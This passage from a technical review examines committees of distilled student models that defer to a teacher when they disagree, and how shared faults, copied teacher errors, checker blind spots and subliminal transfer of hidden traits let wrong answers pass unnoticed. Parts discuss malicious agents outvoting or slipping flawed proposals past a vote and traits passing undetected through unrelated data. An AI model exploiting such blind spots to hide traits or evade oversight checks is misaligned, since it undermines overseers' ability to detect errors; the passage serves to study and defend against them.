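| GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, same rule | 38% | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, same rule | 41% | 61% | 28% |

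Deferring 68 percent of inputs at random would catch 68 percent of the errors, and the same holds for any other share. All five rules do better than random deferral, but the rule based on GPT-4.1's agreement with itself does only slightly better. The two committees of different models catch most of the errors while deferring about two-thirds of the inputs. Differences in the questions and in the strictness of the rules also affect these results, so the table does not isolate the benefit of using different models.

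Deferral helps only if the stronger model is better on the inputs it receives. Ding simulated a scheme that used self-consistency to decide when to pass GPQA questions to a larger version of GPT-4.1. The scheme answered at most 36 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.1 mini alone, because it sent difficult questions to a model that was no better at them. In Chen's test, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the scheme passed questions with low agreement among the answers to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's was 92 percent, so deferral could improve accuracy much more. The scheme was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than deferring the same number of questions at random.

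The all-wrong rates can also overstate what a deferral scheme loses. Chen's 67 models, which included some of the strongest available at the time, all missed the same 17 problems, so calling one of the strongest as the teacher would not have helped on those. The errors that matter most to an operator are the ones where the cheap members agree on a wrong answer and the teacher would have been right, and the overall rates in these studies do not count those separately.

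The newest models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were available by June 2026. Stronger models released since then should make fewer errors, but they were not tested in these studies, so how often they make the same errors as one another is not known from this work. If the trend found by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues has continued, disagreement will expose a smaller share of their remaining errors.

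## Faults that students of one teacher have in common

Most of the language models in the studies in the last section came from different developers. The members of a distilled committee, by contrast, learn from one teacher, often from the same recorded answers, and may also start from the same pretrained weights. The cause of an error determines whether the members will disagree about it and whether the teacher can correct it.

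| Cause of the fault | Would separately trained students disagree? | Would calling the same teacher help? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident of one training run | Yes | Usually |
| Inputs that the distillation data never covered | Sometimes | Only if the teacher can handle them |
| A student too small for the task | Often not | Yes, but often nothing triggers the call |
| An error of the teacher | No | No |
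| A trait carried by starting weights shared with the teacher | No | No, because the teacher has the trait too |

### Accidents of one training run

Chance enters training through the random starting weights and the order of the examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two versions of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs of the smaller version and 2.24 points between runs of the larger one. This spread was partly due to the small size of the test set. The estimated standard deviations with unlimited test data are 0.21 and 2.08 points, so only the larger version's runs differed much in quality. If a committee includes a student from an unlucky run, the other members are unlikely to repeat its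 extra errors, so they will disagree with it on those inputs.

Distillation adds another source of chance, because a teacher that samples its answers may answer the same input differently each time. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, worked out the effect for linear regression. The teacher's answer is a weighted sum of the input's features plus random noise, and the student fits its own weights to *n* such answers. If the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, their formula for the student's expected squared error simplifies to

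*B* + σ²*p*/*n* + *v*.

Here *B* is the average squared difference between the teacher's noise-free answer and the true rule, σ² is the variance of the teacher's noise, and *p* is the number of weights. The last term, *v*, is random variation in the true values, which no model can predict.

Suppose *B* is 0.25, σ² is 4, and the student fits 10 weights to 1,000 answers. The middle term is 0.04, which is the variance among students that each learn from a new sample of the teacher's answers. That variance would still be 0.04 if *B* were 25, so the students' disagreement measures the teacher's noise and contains no information about the teacher's error.

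If all the students learn from the same 1,000 recorded answers, comparing the students won't reveal even the random errors in those answers. Linear regression has only one best fit, so the students will be identical and repeat the same errors. Neural networks would still differ because of their random starting weights, but an operator can make random errors in the teacher's answers easier to detect by sampling a new set of answers for each student.

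### Reliability amplification

Accidents are more harmful when a system builds one answer from many, as iterated amplification does. If ten copies of a model each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and any failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10 percent of the time. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a procedure for bringing that rate back down. He modelled a system as a random draw that produces a trustworthy agent with probability 1 − ε and a malicious one with probability ε. The procedure has four steps:

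1. Draw three agents separately.
2. Let them discuss the decision, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Take the action with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie.

In the best case, two trustworthy agents always recognise a sound proposal and outvote a malicious one. The procedure then fails only if at least two of the three agents are malicious, which has probability

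3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

When ε is small, the failure rate is of order ε². If ε is 1 percent, the failure rate falls to 0.03 percent, or about one decision in 3,400.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the trustworthy agents agree on what counts as a good action, which is difficult when many actions are good. Suppose a request has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1 percent. Christiano thought agents would probably recognise good proposals only some of the time. The failure rate would then fall by a constant factor instead of to order ε².

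The agents also need similar abilities, because a much more capable malicious agent could propose an action with a flaw that the others can't see. Students of the same size and training should meet this condition. Finally, discussion leaves the agents less time for the decision itself.

Voting is harder to use for sequences of actions than for single decisions. Suppose three agents are writing a program, each with a different design in mind. Once the vote adopts one agent's opening lines, only that agent knows how the rest should go. If it fails later, the other two can't take over, so having three agents no longer protects against the failure. Christiano's answer was that the agents would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Students that choose each action from the current state alone have no private plans, but the group can still switch between incompatible routes if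 a different member wins the vote at each step.

A commenter objected that voting makes matters worse on any input where most agents fail. The next table shows two cases, assuming that agents fail independently and that all failing agents give the same wrong answer. The last two rows are for a scheme that defers unless all three agents agree.

| | Each agent fails 1% of the time | Each agent fails 60% of the time |
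|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 1% | 60% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 0.03% | 64.8% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.0001% | 21.6% |
| The three disagree, so the scheme defers | 2.97% | 72% |

When groups of three vote instead of single agents, the 64.8 percent rises to 71.6 percent. Deferral does much better than voting here because it sends 72 percent of cases to the teacher, but it still keeps a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time.

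The average failure rate isn't enough to tell which case applies. Suppose agents fail 60 percent of the time on one input in 60 and never fail on the rest. Their average failure rate is 1 percent, as in the first case, but a majority vote raises it to 1.08 percent instead of cutting it to 0.03 percent. This is the effect of uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

The commenter also suggested that ε should cover only failures that don't depend on the input, and that inputs on which most agents fail should be treated as a separate problem, called security amplification. On that reading, reliability amplification addresses failures that arise by chance in one training run. The other faults in this section all produce inputs on which most or all students fail.

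### Inputs that the distillation data never covered

On inputs unlike those in the distillation data, each student applies whatever rule it happened to learn in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much such rules vary between training runs. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial random weights of a small output layer. The copies learned from human labels, not from a teacher, but distilled students face the same problem with unfamiliar inputs.

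On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on HANS, whose harder half contains pairs of sentences that share words but do not follow from each other. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for matching words will label this pair as an implication. On swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

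The table covers the five kinds of sentence in the most variable part of the test. The last column is calculated from the average accuracies. If copies are wrong on a kind of sentence with average probability *e*, five random copies will all be wrong on at least *e*⁵ of those sentences on average, and on more if some are harder than others. HANS has only two possible answers, so copies that are all wrong also agree.

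| Kind of sentence | Accuracy of the 100 copies | Average accuracy | Five copies agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 12–72% | 45% | At least 5% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4–76% | 41% | At least 7% |
| Relative clauses | 9–67% | 33% | At least 14% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0–66% | 19% | At least 35% |
| Passives | 0–4% | 1% | At least 95% |

A committee of five copies would flag most sentences of the first three kinds but almost none of the passives, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On three other kinds of sentence elsewhere in the test, no copy was right more than 3 percent of the time. Copies therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs only when training can lead to different rules for them, and they will agree on wrong answers if nearly all of them learn the same wrong rule.

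*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the same 100 copies fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups occupy separate valleys of the loss landscape. A committee needs members from both groups to disagree reliably on these sentences, but an operator who trains five students cannot control which group each one falls into. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce more variety, which is one reason to consider different base models.

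The copies also shared errors on familiar inputs. All 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, or 5.4 percent, about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of those pairs seem to have the wrong label, while others require counting or knowledge of the world. The test had three possible labels, so copies that were wrong on the same pair may have chosen different wrong labels.

### Students too small for the task

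A student that is too small to represent the teacher's rule can also fail on inputs that the distillation data covers well. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for numbers between 0.3 and 0.9 and "no" for other numbers between 0 and 1. The teacher has learned this rule, but a student can learn only a single cut-off with "yes" on one side. Its best option is to answer "yes" above 0.3, which is wrong for every number above 0.9. With enough data, five students will all put their cut-offs close to 0.3. They will agree on the wrong answer for a tenth of all inputs, although calling the teacher would have corrected each one.

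Small students sometimes disagree. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right answer is "yes" only between 0.3 and 0.7, and each student can use only one cutoff. A student can answer "yes" above 0.3 or "yes" below 0.7, and either rule is wrong on 30 percent of inputs. A committee with both kinds of student will disagree on exactly the inputs that one of them gets wrong. Such ties between equally good rules are probably uncommon in practice, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among language models does not detect errors caused by limited capacity.

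*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) tested small students on a year of encrypted internet traffic. The students had to identify which of 102 web services a connection belonged to. In one experiment, Abbasi added an artificial clue to the training data. The clue pointed to the right service in a set share of cases and was random in the rest. Reliance on the clue is a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, on a test where the clue is always right, minus its score on a test where the clue is always wrong.

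| Share of training examples with a reliable clue | Teacher (2.3 million parameters) | Student trained directly (101,000) | Distilled student (101,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

In the first two rows, both small students relied on the clue about twice as much as the teacher did. Distillation made little difference, so the likely cause is the students' size. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and Abbasi did not measure whether the runs made errors on the same connections. But if every small student relies on the same clue, they will all tend to choose the same wrong service when that clue is misleading.

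A small student can have enough capacity to learn well from its teacher. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled networks that identify sprays of particles from top quarks at the Large Hadron Collider. One student with about 20,000 parameters outperformed every published network trained from scratch for the task, including some with millions of parameters. An operator therefore has to measure how well a student copies its teacher instead of inferring it from the student's size.

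### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student can be wrong because it failed to copy a right answer from its teacher or because it copied a wrong one. The table shows what a deferral scheme does in each case, for questions with two possible answers.

| Teacher's answer | Students | What the scheme does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All copy it | Keeps the right answer |
| Right | Some fail to copy it | Calls the teacher, which corrects the error |
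| Right | All fail to copy it | Keeps a wrong answer that the teacher would have corrected |
| Wrong | All copy it | Keeps a wrong answer that the teacher would have repeated |
| Wrong | Some fail to copy it | Calls the teacher, which returns the wrong answer |

In the last row, some of the students were right, and calling the teacher replaces their answer with a wrong one. This can happen often if the teacher is weak. Agarwal and colleagues distilled five students from ParT, the weakest of their six teachers, and all five were more accurate than ParT. The students had learned partly from the true labels, so they could improve on the teacher's answers.

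Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, give a way to separate the two faults. For numerical answers, let *t*₀ be the true value, *t* the teacher's answer and *s* the student's. The copying error is half the average of (*t* − *s*)², and the true error is half the average of (*t*₀ − *s*)². The gap between them is

true error − copying error = ½ · average of (*t*₀ − *t*)² + average of (*t*₀ − *t*)(*t* − *s*).

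If the true value for an input is 10, the teacher answers 8 and the student answers 7, then the student's copying error, measured as half the squared difference, is 0.5. Its true error is 4.5, so the gap is 4. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the copying error is zero and the gap is 2, which is the teacher's own error.

Hara and Hino studied small networks in which the true rule depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the student's true error without changing its training or its copying error. Larger students copied the teacher better, but the gap hardly changed. Similarly, the members of a committee train only on the teacher's answers, so a factor missing from those answers can't affect how much they disagree. Random mistakes by a teacher are less serious because a student can average them out, and Hara and Hino cite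 earlier models in which a student became more accurate than its noisy teacher this way.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled each of six teacher networks into five students with different architectures. The students repeated errors that only their own teacher made, even though the true labels had 30 percent of the weight in the training loss. Changing a student's architecture is therefore not enough to protect a committee from its teacher's errors.

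#### A blind spot in the checker

Many developers filter a teacher's outputs with an automatic checker before training students on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in text-to-image models in *What to Practice and What to Trust*. Their teacher had learned to place objects by trial and error, rewarded by a rule that compared the positions of boxes drawn around the objects. For "a cup on top of a book", the rule required only that the cup be higher than the book. The teacher often drew the upper object floating, and a checker based on the same kind of rule accepted the picture. An AI model audited 119 accepted "on top of" pictures and judged that 40 showed floating objects.

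The student model scored 94.0 before distillation on a test of whether objects touched as requested, and the teacher scored 77.3. Training on the teacher's checked pictures lowered the students' scores to between 84.9 and 88.6. In a direct comparison, a better checker, which also asked an AI model whether the objects touched, raised the score from 84.2 to 89.9.

Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the 119 well-checked pictures with floating ones, leaving the other training pictures alone.

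| Floating pictures among the 119 | Share of all 1,000 training pictures | Score for touching objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.9 |
| 28% | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 55% | 6.5% | 81.8 |
| 82% | 9.8% | 76.1 |

The score fell at every step in all three training runs. Scores on a broader test of counting and positions changed by between -1.0 and +0.5 points, so an operator who looked only at that test would have missed the problem. Sana, a second student with a different architecture, showed the same weakness, scoring 75.3 with the simple checker and 82.6 with the better one. These are average scores, and the two students may draw floating objects for different requests. A committee might therefore catch some cases, but the scheme would then defer them to a teacher with the same fault.

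The simple checker still helped with errors it could detect. On the broader test, students trained on unchecked pictures scored 84.8, close to the teacher's 85.4, while students trained on checked pictures scored 90.5. The checker also did no harm with another teacher, Qwen-Image, which rarely drew floating objects. The danger is a fault that the teacher has and the checker can't detect.

#### What students did not inherit

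Abbasi's study is a useful check on the idea that students inherit everything from their teacher. It compared students of a committee of five networks with students of a single wide network that was equally accurate. Abbasi registered ten predictions before seeing any test results. The results supported two, went in the opposite direction for three and gave no support for the other five.

The first successful prediction concerned how familiar each connection was to a classifier. Distilled students' familiarity rankings matched their own teacher's slightly more closely than a directly trained student's did. The shift in rank correlation was 0.007 for students of the committee and 0.026 for students of the wide network. It appeared only when Abbasi softened the teachers' probabilities, which gives more weight to the less likely answers. Without softening, the teachers put almost all their probability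 on one answer, and the students showed no shift toward their own teacher.

The other success was that a teacher trained with the artificial clue passed its overconfidence to students never exposed to the clue. The effect was small, with the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rising by 0.0086. Contrary to the prediction, those students became slightly better at recognising traffic from unknown services.

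The other two reversals came from tests of ageing. Abbasi expected the teacher's advantage at recognising unknown services to grow over 35 weeks, but it shrank by both measures. Four of the five unsupported predictions were either that distillation would improve recognition of unknown services or that a method designed to preserve the spread among the teacher's members would improve it further. The fifth was that distilled students would rely more on a visible clue than directly trained students would.

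The results mean that an operator can't assume a student has inherited a particular weakness from its teacher. But softening the probabilities did pass on one weakness. When unknown services resembled familiar ones, a directly trained student ranked a known connection as more familiar than an unknown one 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for a student of the five-network committee and 80.5 percent for the committee itself.

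### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can take on a teacher's trait even when nothing in the training data mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the numbers, after which the student also showed a preference for owls. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning.

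Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise. If a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, one small enough step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss and a teacher whose weights differ from the student's by a small amount *d*:

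1. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs for a small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*.
2. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*.
3. The dot product of this change with *d* is η|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The step is therefore towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

The inputs affect *J*, but the result holds for any inputs, including requests for numbers. Committee members that all start from the teacher's base model will therefore tend to acquire the same trait, even if each learns from different data. If the trait leads to a wrong answer, the members are likely to agree on that answer.

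The effect extends to skills as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had been trained to count the letters in words and then answered general instructions. Training a student on those answers made it better at counting letters.

Egan and colleagues used the consistency of the effect to look for unknown traits. They fine-tuned the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compared the changes in its weights. A trait should change the weights by nearly the same amount each time, while the change from a useful skill should vary with the task. Their method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance, so a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. Exaggerating the highest-scoring direction in a model makes the trait visible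 in its answers. The method recovered preferences for animals without being told what to look for, but it works only if the trait is more consistent than the skills.

#### Whether the trait needs shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggested that an operator could prevent the transfer by choosing a different base model for the students. In Blank and colleagues' explanation, telling the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector (a fixed list of values) to its internal activations, and training on the outputs teaches the student a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that affects one model's numbers does little to help predict another's.

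*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer does not require shared weights. The experiments used small language models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Students learned from numbers written by a teacher with a favourite animal, and controls learned from numbers written by a model without one. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column is the median increase among those students, compared with matching controls.

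| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

With neither in common, 5,010 students exceeded every control, far more than chance would explain. Transfer was usually weak, but in one case the increase was 61.1 points. Part of the signal was how often the teacher wrote each number. Artificial sequences with the same frequencies, but otherwise random, kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same small model, and a different model could also learn from those frequencies.

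*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student answered "cat" 57 to 80 percent of the time, while a Llama student did so only a few percent of the time. Before training, the Llama model had never given that answer in 1,000 responses. Each setting had only one training run, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same difference.

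The two sets of findings are compatible if shared weights make transfer much stronger without being necessary for it. The main exception is training on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written answers. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the transfer was stronger than when the teacher came from the student's own base model.

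That result is easier to explain because the probabilities include those for the animal's name, even where the text never mentions it. In a related test that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the training loss eliminated almost all the transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with very small models and harmless preferences, and some of their strongest results between different models came after so much training that the students' general language ability had declined.

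An operator worried that students will inherit an unknown trait from their teacher can reduce the risk by starting at least one student from a different base model and training it on the teacher's written answers, not its probabilities. If that student avoids the trait and the others don't, the committee will disagree. The scheme must then send the input to a person or a different teacher, because the original teacher also has the trait.

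## Testing a committee for errors hidden by agreement

When every member gives the same wrong answer, the scheme keeps the input and logs it like any other. To find such errors, the operator has to check answers even when the members agree. A random check of kept inputs should come first, because it requires no assumptions about why the members fail.

### Checking a random sample of kept inputs

The operator draws a random sample of *n* kept inputs, gets a trusted answer to each from a person or a stronger system, and counts the committee's errors. If it made none, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, as in the threshold test, because at that rate the chance of finding no errors, (1 − 3/*n*)^*n*, is about 5 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this limit to surgeons who had treated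 more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Kept inputs checked, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors still possible per million kept inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One error in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. The limit applies only to the average error rate over all kept inputs. If one kind of document makes up 1 percent of those inputs, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 such documents, and the limit for that kind is about 10 percent even if the sample shows no errors on them. An operator who worries about a rare kind of input should sample it separately.

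Random checks can't show that failures are as rare as one in a million. If they are that rare, a sample of 3,000 inputs has a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. Checking three million inputs at five minutes each would take one person about 125 working years. The teacher could check them faster, but it would have to process all three million, just as if they had all been deferred.

The limit assumes that the checker is right. Suppose 2 percent of kept answers are wrong and the teacher would repeat three-quarters of those errors. In a sample of 3,000, about 60 answers are wrong, but the teacher disagrees with only 15 of them, so the estimated error rate is 0.5 percent. If the teacher would repeat all 60 errors, it finds none and the operator calculates a limit of 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the true rate. The teacher's check is still useful because the 15 errors it finds are the ones that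 deferral would have corrected. A person could look for the others by checking 300 of the same inputs. About six of those answers would be wrong, and the teacher would have accepted four or five of the six. The person should answer each question before seeing the committee's answer. Where possible, a direct test, such as running a program or measuring a quantity, is better than a check by the teacher or a person.

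The operator should also record near misses, where most members made the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of pairwise comparisons in which both members give the same wrong answer. In its example, five models classify three inputs, which makes 30 comparisons. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, or 40 percent, and different wrong answers in 7. Like pairwise correlations, these counts don't determine how often all five models agree on a wrong answer, so the operator should count unanimous errors separately.

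### Planting a known fault

A random sample is unlikely to contain many examples of a rare fault. The operator can deliberately introduce such a fault into a committee built only for testing, then count how often the members disagree on the inputs it affects.

The simplest fault is a gap in the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained committees only on ImageNet's dog photographs, then compared the entropy of their predictions on dogs and on other images as they added members. That experiment had no teacher. A published experiment that withholds a class from several students of one teacher and counts their disagreements is hard to find, but the design is straightforward:

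1. Choose a class of inputs that the teacher answers well, such as invoices in a foreign currency, and remove every example from the distillation data.
2. Train a committee on the remaining data with the usual recipe, and a second committee on all the data for comparison.
3. Run both committees on inputs of the withheld class whose right answers are known.
4. Count the four possible outcomes, and repeat the test with other classes and new random starts.

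Here is an invented result for 500 withheld inputs:

| Members | Most common answer | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | 120 |
| Disagree | Right | 80 |
| Disagree | Wrong | 210 |
| Agree | Wrong | 90 |

This committee defers 210 of its 300 errors, or 70 percent. It answers another 210 inputs without deferring, and 90 of those answers, or 43 percent, are wrong. If foreign invoices made up 0.5 percent of all inputs, these hidden errors would affect about one input in 1,100, and a random check of 300 inputs would miss them about three times in four. The second committee shows how many of the errors come from the gap and how many would have occurred anyway.

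An earlier finding gives some reason to expect a poor result. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) describes a classifier that missed a small region of one class and assigned high probability to its wrong answers there. Combining networks helped near boundaries that the classifier had learned, but not in the missed region. A classifier can miss a region because it has too little training data or is too simple to represent the boundary, and both are plausible in a distilled student.

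The operator can also plant an error in the teacher. For example, the operator can instruct a teacher to read every date as month first, distil a committee from its answers, and test the committee on dates written day first. Wang and colleagues' floating objects and Abbasi's artificial clue were similar planted faults, but neither study counted disagreements among students. Nearly all the students will probably copy an error that the teacher makes every time, so they will rarely disagree about it. This test is therefore most useful for checking the other safeguards, such as a second teacher or human review.

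A good result applies only to faults like the planted one. The members may disagree about foreign invoices because these look so unusual, yet still agree on inputs affected by a subtler gap in the training data. The operator should therefore also withhold some classes that closely resemble the remaining data.

### Claims that contradict each other

The checks so far need correct answers, which may be expensive or unavailable. Logic can expose some errors without them. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One such pair is "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor because the true rate of false agreement can't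 be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10 percent. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, which makes the consistency floor 6 percent. If both reject the true claim in the other 4, their answers are consistent and look exactly like two correct verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues call such an error a flip.

No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the shared flips. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing the models' answers, so the answers are consistent with either. Without labels, the only upper limit on shared flips is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. For written answers, the median limit ranged from 71 to 94 percent across the four datasets, while median false agreement ranged from 2 to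 33 percent.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the models. For written answers at the usual threshold, it was 71 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset, partly because the models answered yes too often and so accepted both claims. Adjusting the threshold to correct for this lowered the share to 30 to 78 percent. Probes trained on both claims of each pair contradicted themselves less. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the floor accounted for only 5 percent of the false agreement between probes of one type, and shared flips made up 73 percent. A low floor can therefore mean that the models are consistent, even if they are wrong.

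An operator can extend the test to five members by counting the pairs in which all five accept both claims. Each pair must contain exactly one true claim. "The drug is safe for adults" and "The drug is safe for children" would not work as a pair, because both may be true and accepting both would not prove an error. The test doubles the number of runs, but the operator can also use it during deployment by deferring any input on which a member contradicts itself.

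### Estimating error rates from agreement

Several methods use agreement to estimate accuracy without any right answers. The oldest comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of their method, describes two steps that repeat:

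1. Use the current estimates of the observers' error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each observer's error rate again.

Suppose three members answer yes-or-no questions, with estimated error rates of 10, 10 and 30 percent, and both answers are equally common. The first two say yes and the third says no. The relative weight of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.243, and the weight of "no" is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.007. The method therefore gives "yes" a probability of 97 percent. In the second step, it counts this input as 0.97 of an error for the third member and 0.03 for each of the other two.

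The multiplication assumes that the members' errors are independent given the right answer. If all three say yes, the calculated probability of "yes" rises to 99.5 percent, even if they share a misconception. Shared errors therefore make the members look more accurate than they are. Suppose five members all make the same mistake on 5 percent of inputs and err independently on 1 percent of the rest. Each is wrong on about 6 percent of inputs, but the method will estimate an error rate of about 1 percent.

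Two models can't agree on a wrong answer more often than the better one errs, so Gorbett and colleagues used the smaller of the two estimated error rates as an upper limit on false agreement. For written answers, actual false agreement exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset, which means the smaller estimate was too low in those cases. On film reviews, it exceeded the limit in 51 of 78.

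#### When disagreement equals the error rate

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a simpler way to estimate the error rate, by measuring how often two networks disagree on unlabelled images. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks were wrong on 33.7 percent of test images on average, and two of them disagreed on 30.7 percent, so the disagreement rate would have been a fairly good estimate of the error rate. When the networks in a pair also had disjoint training data, the average error rate was 33.6 percent and the disagreement rate was 34.8 percent.

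They proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the committee is calibrated, meaning, for example, that an answer chosen by 80 percent of all possible members is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose there are two possible answers, and consider the inputs where 80 percent of members choose "yes". Two random members disagree on these inputs with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. "Yes" is right on 80 percent of them, where a random member errs with probability 0.2, and wrong on the other 20 percent, where a random member errs with probability 0.8. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 percent.

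Calibration in this sense requires every unanimous answer to be right. If all possible members give the same wrong answer to an input, this condition fails, although the overall rates of disagreement and error may still be close. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that disagreement is higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others, and that these differences roughly cancel out.

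Even if the disagreement rate exactly equals the error rate, deferring only when members disagree can miss many errors. On yes-or-no questions, two members disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of *e* and both are wrong on a fraction *F* of inputs, they disagree on 2(*e* − *F*) of inputs. When that equals *e*, *F* is *e*/2. The disagreement rate then gives each member's error rate exactly, but disagreement reveals only half of each member's errors, because the other half are shared. The two students in the high-low game also shared half of their errors.

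The equality also becomes less reliable under distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and found that the equality held approximately for most combinations of training and test style when the networks were pretrained. It failed when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

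Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular. An operator needs labels to check that a committee is calibrated on new inputs, and could use those labels to measure the committee's errors directly. In their tests with 25 networks, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse on a shifted test set. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship may be useful in practice, but calibration does not explain it. For distilled students, disagreement could at most estimate how often they fail to copy the teacher.

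#### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement to predict how far accuracy falls on new data. They observed that when models' accuracies on familiar and new inputs lie on a straight line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks usually lie on nearly the same line. The operator can find the second line without labels for the new inputs:

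1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar inputs and on new ones.
2. Convert each rate to a probit, which expresses a proportion as a number of standard deviations on a normal curve (95 percent becomes 1.645).
3. Fit a straight line that predicts agreement on new inputs from agreement on familiar ones.
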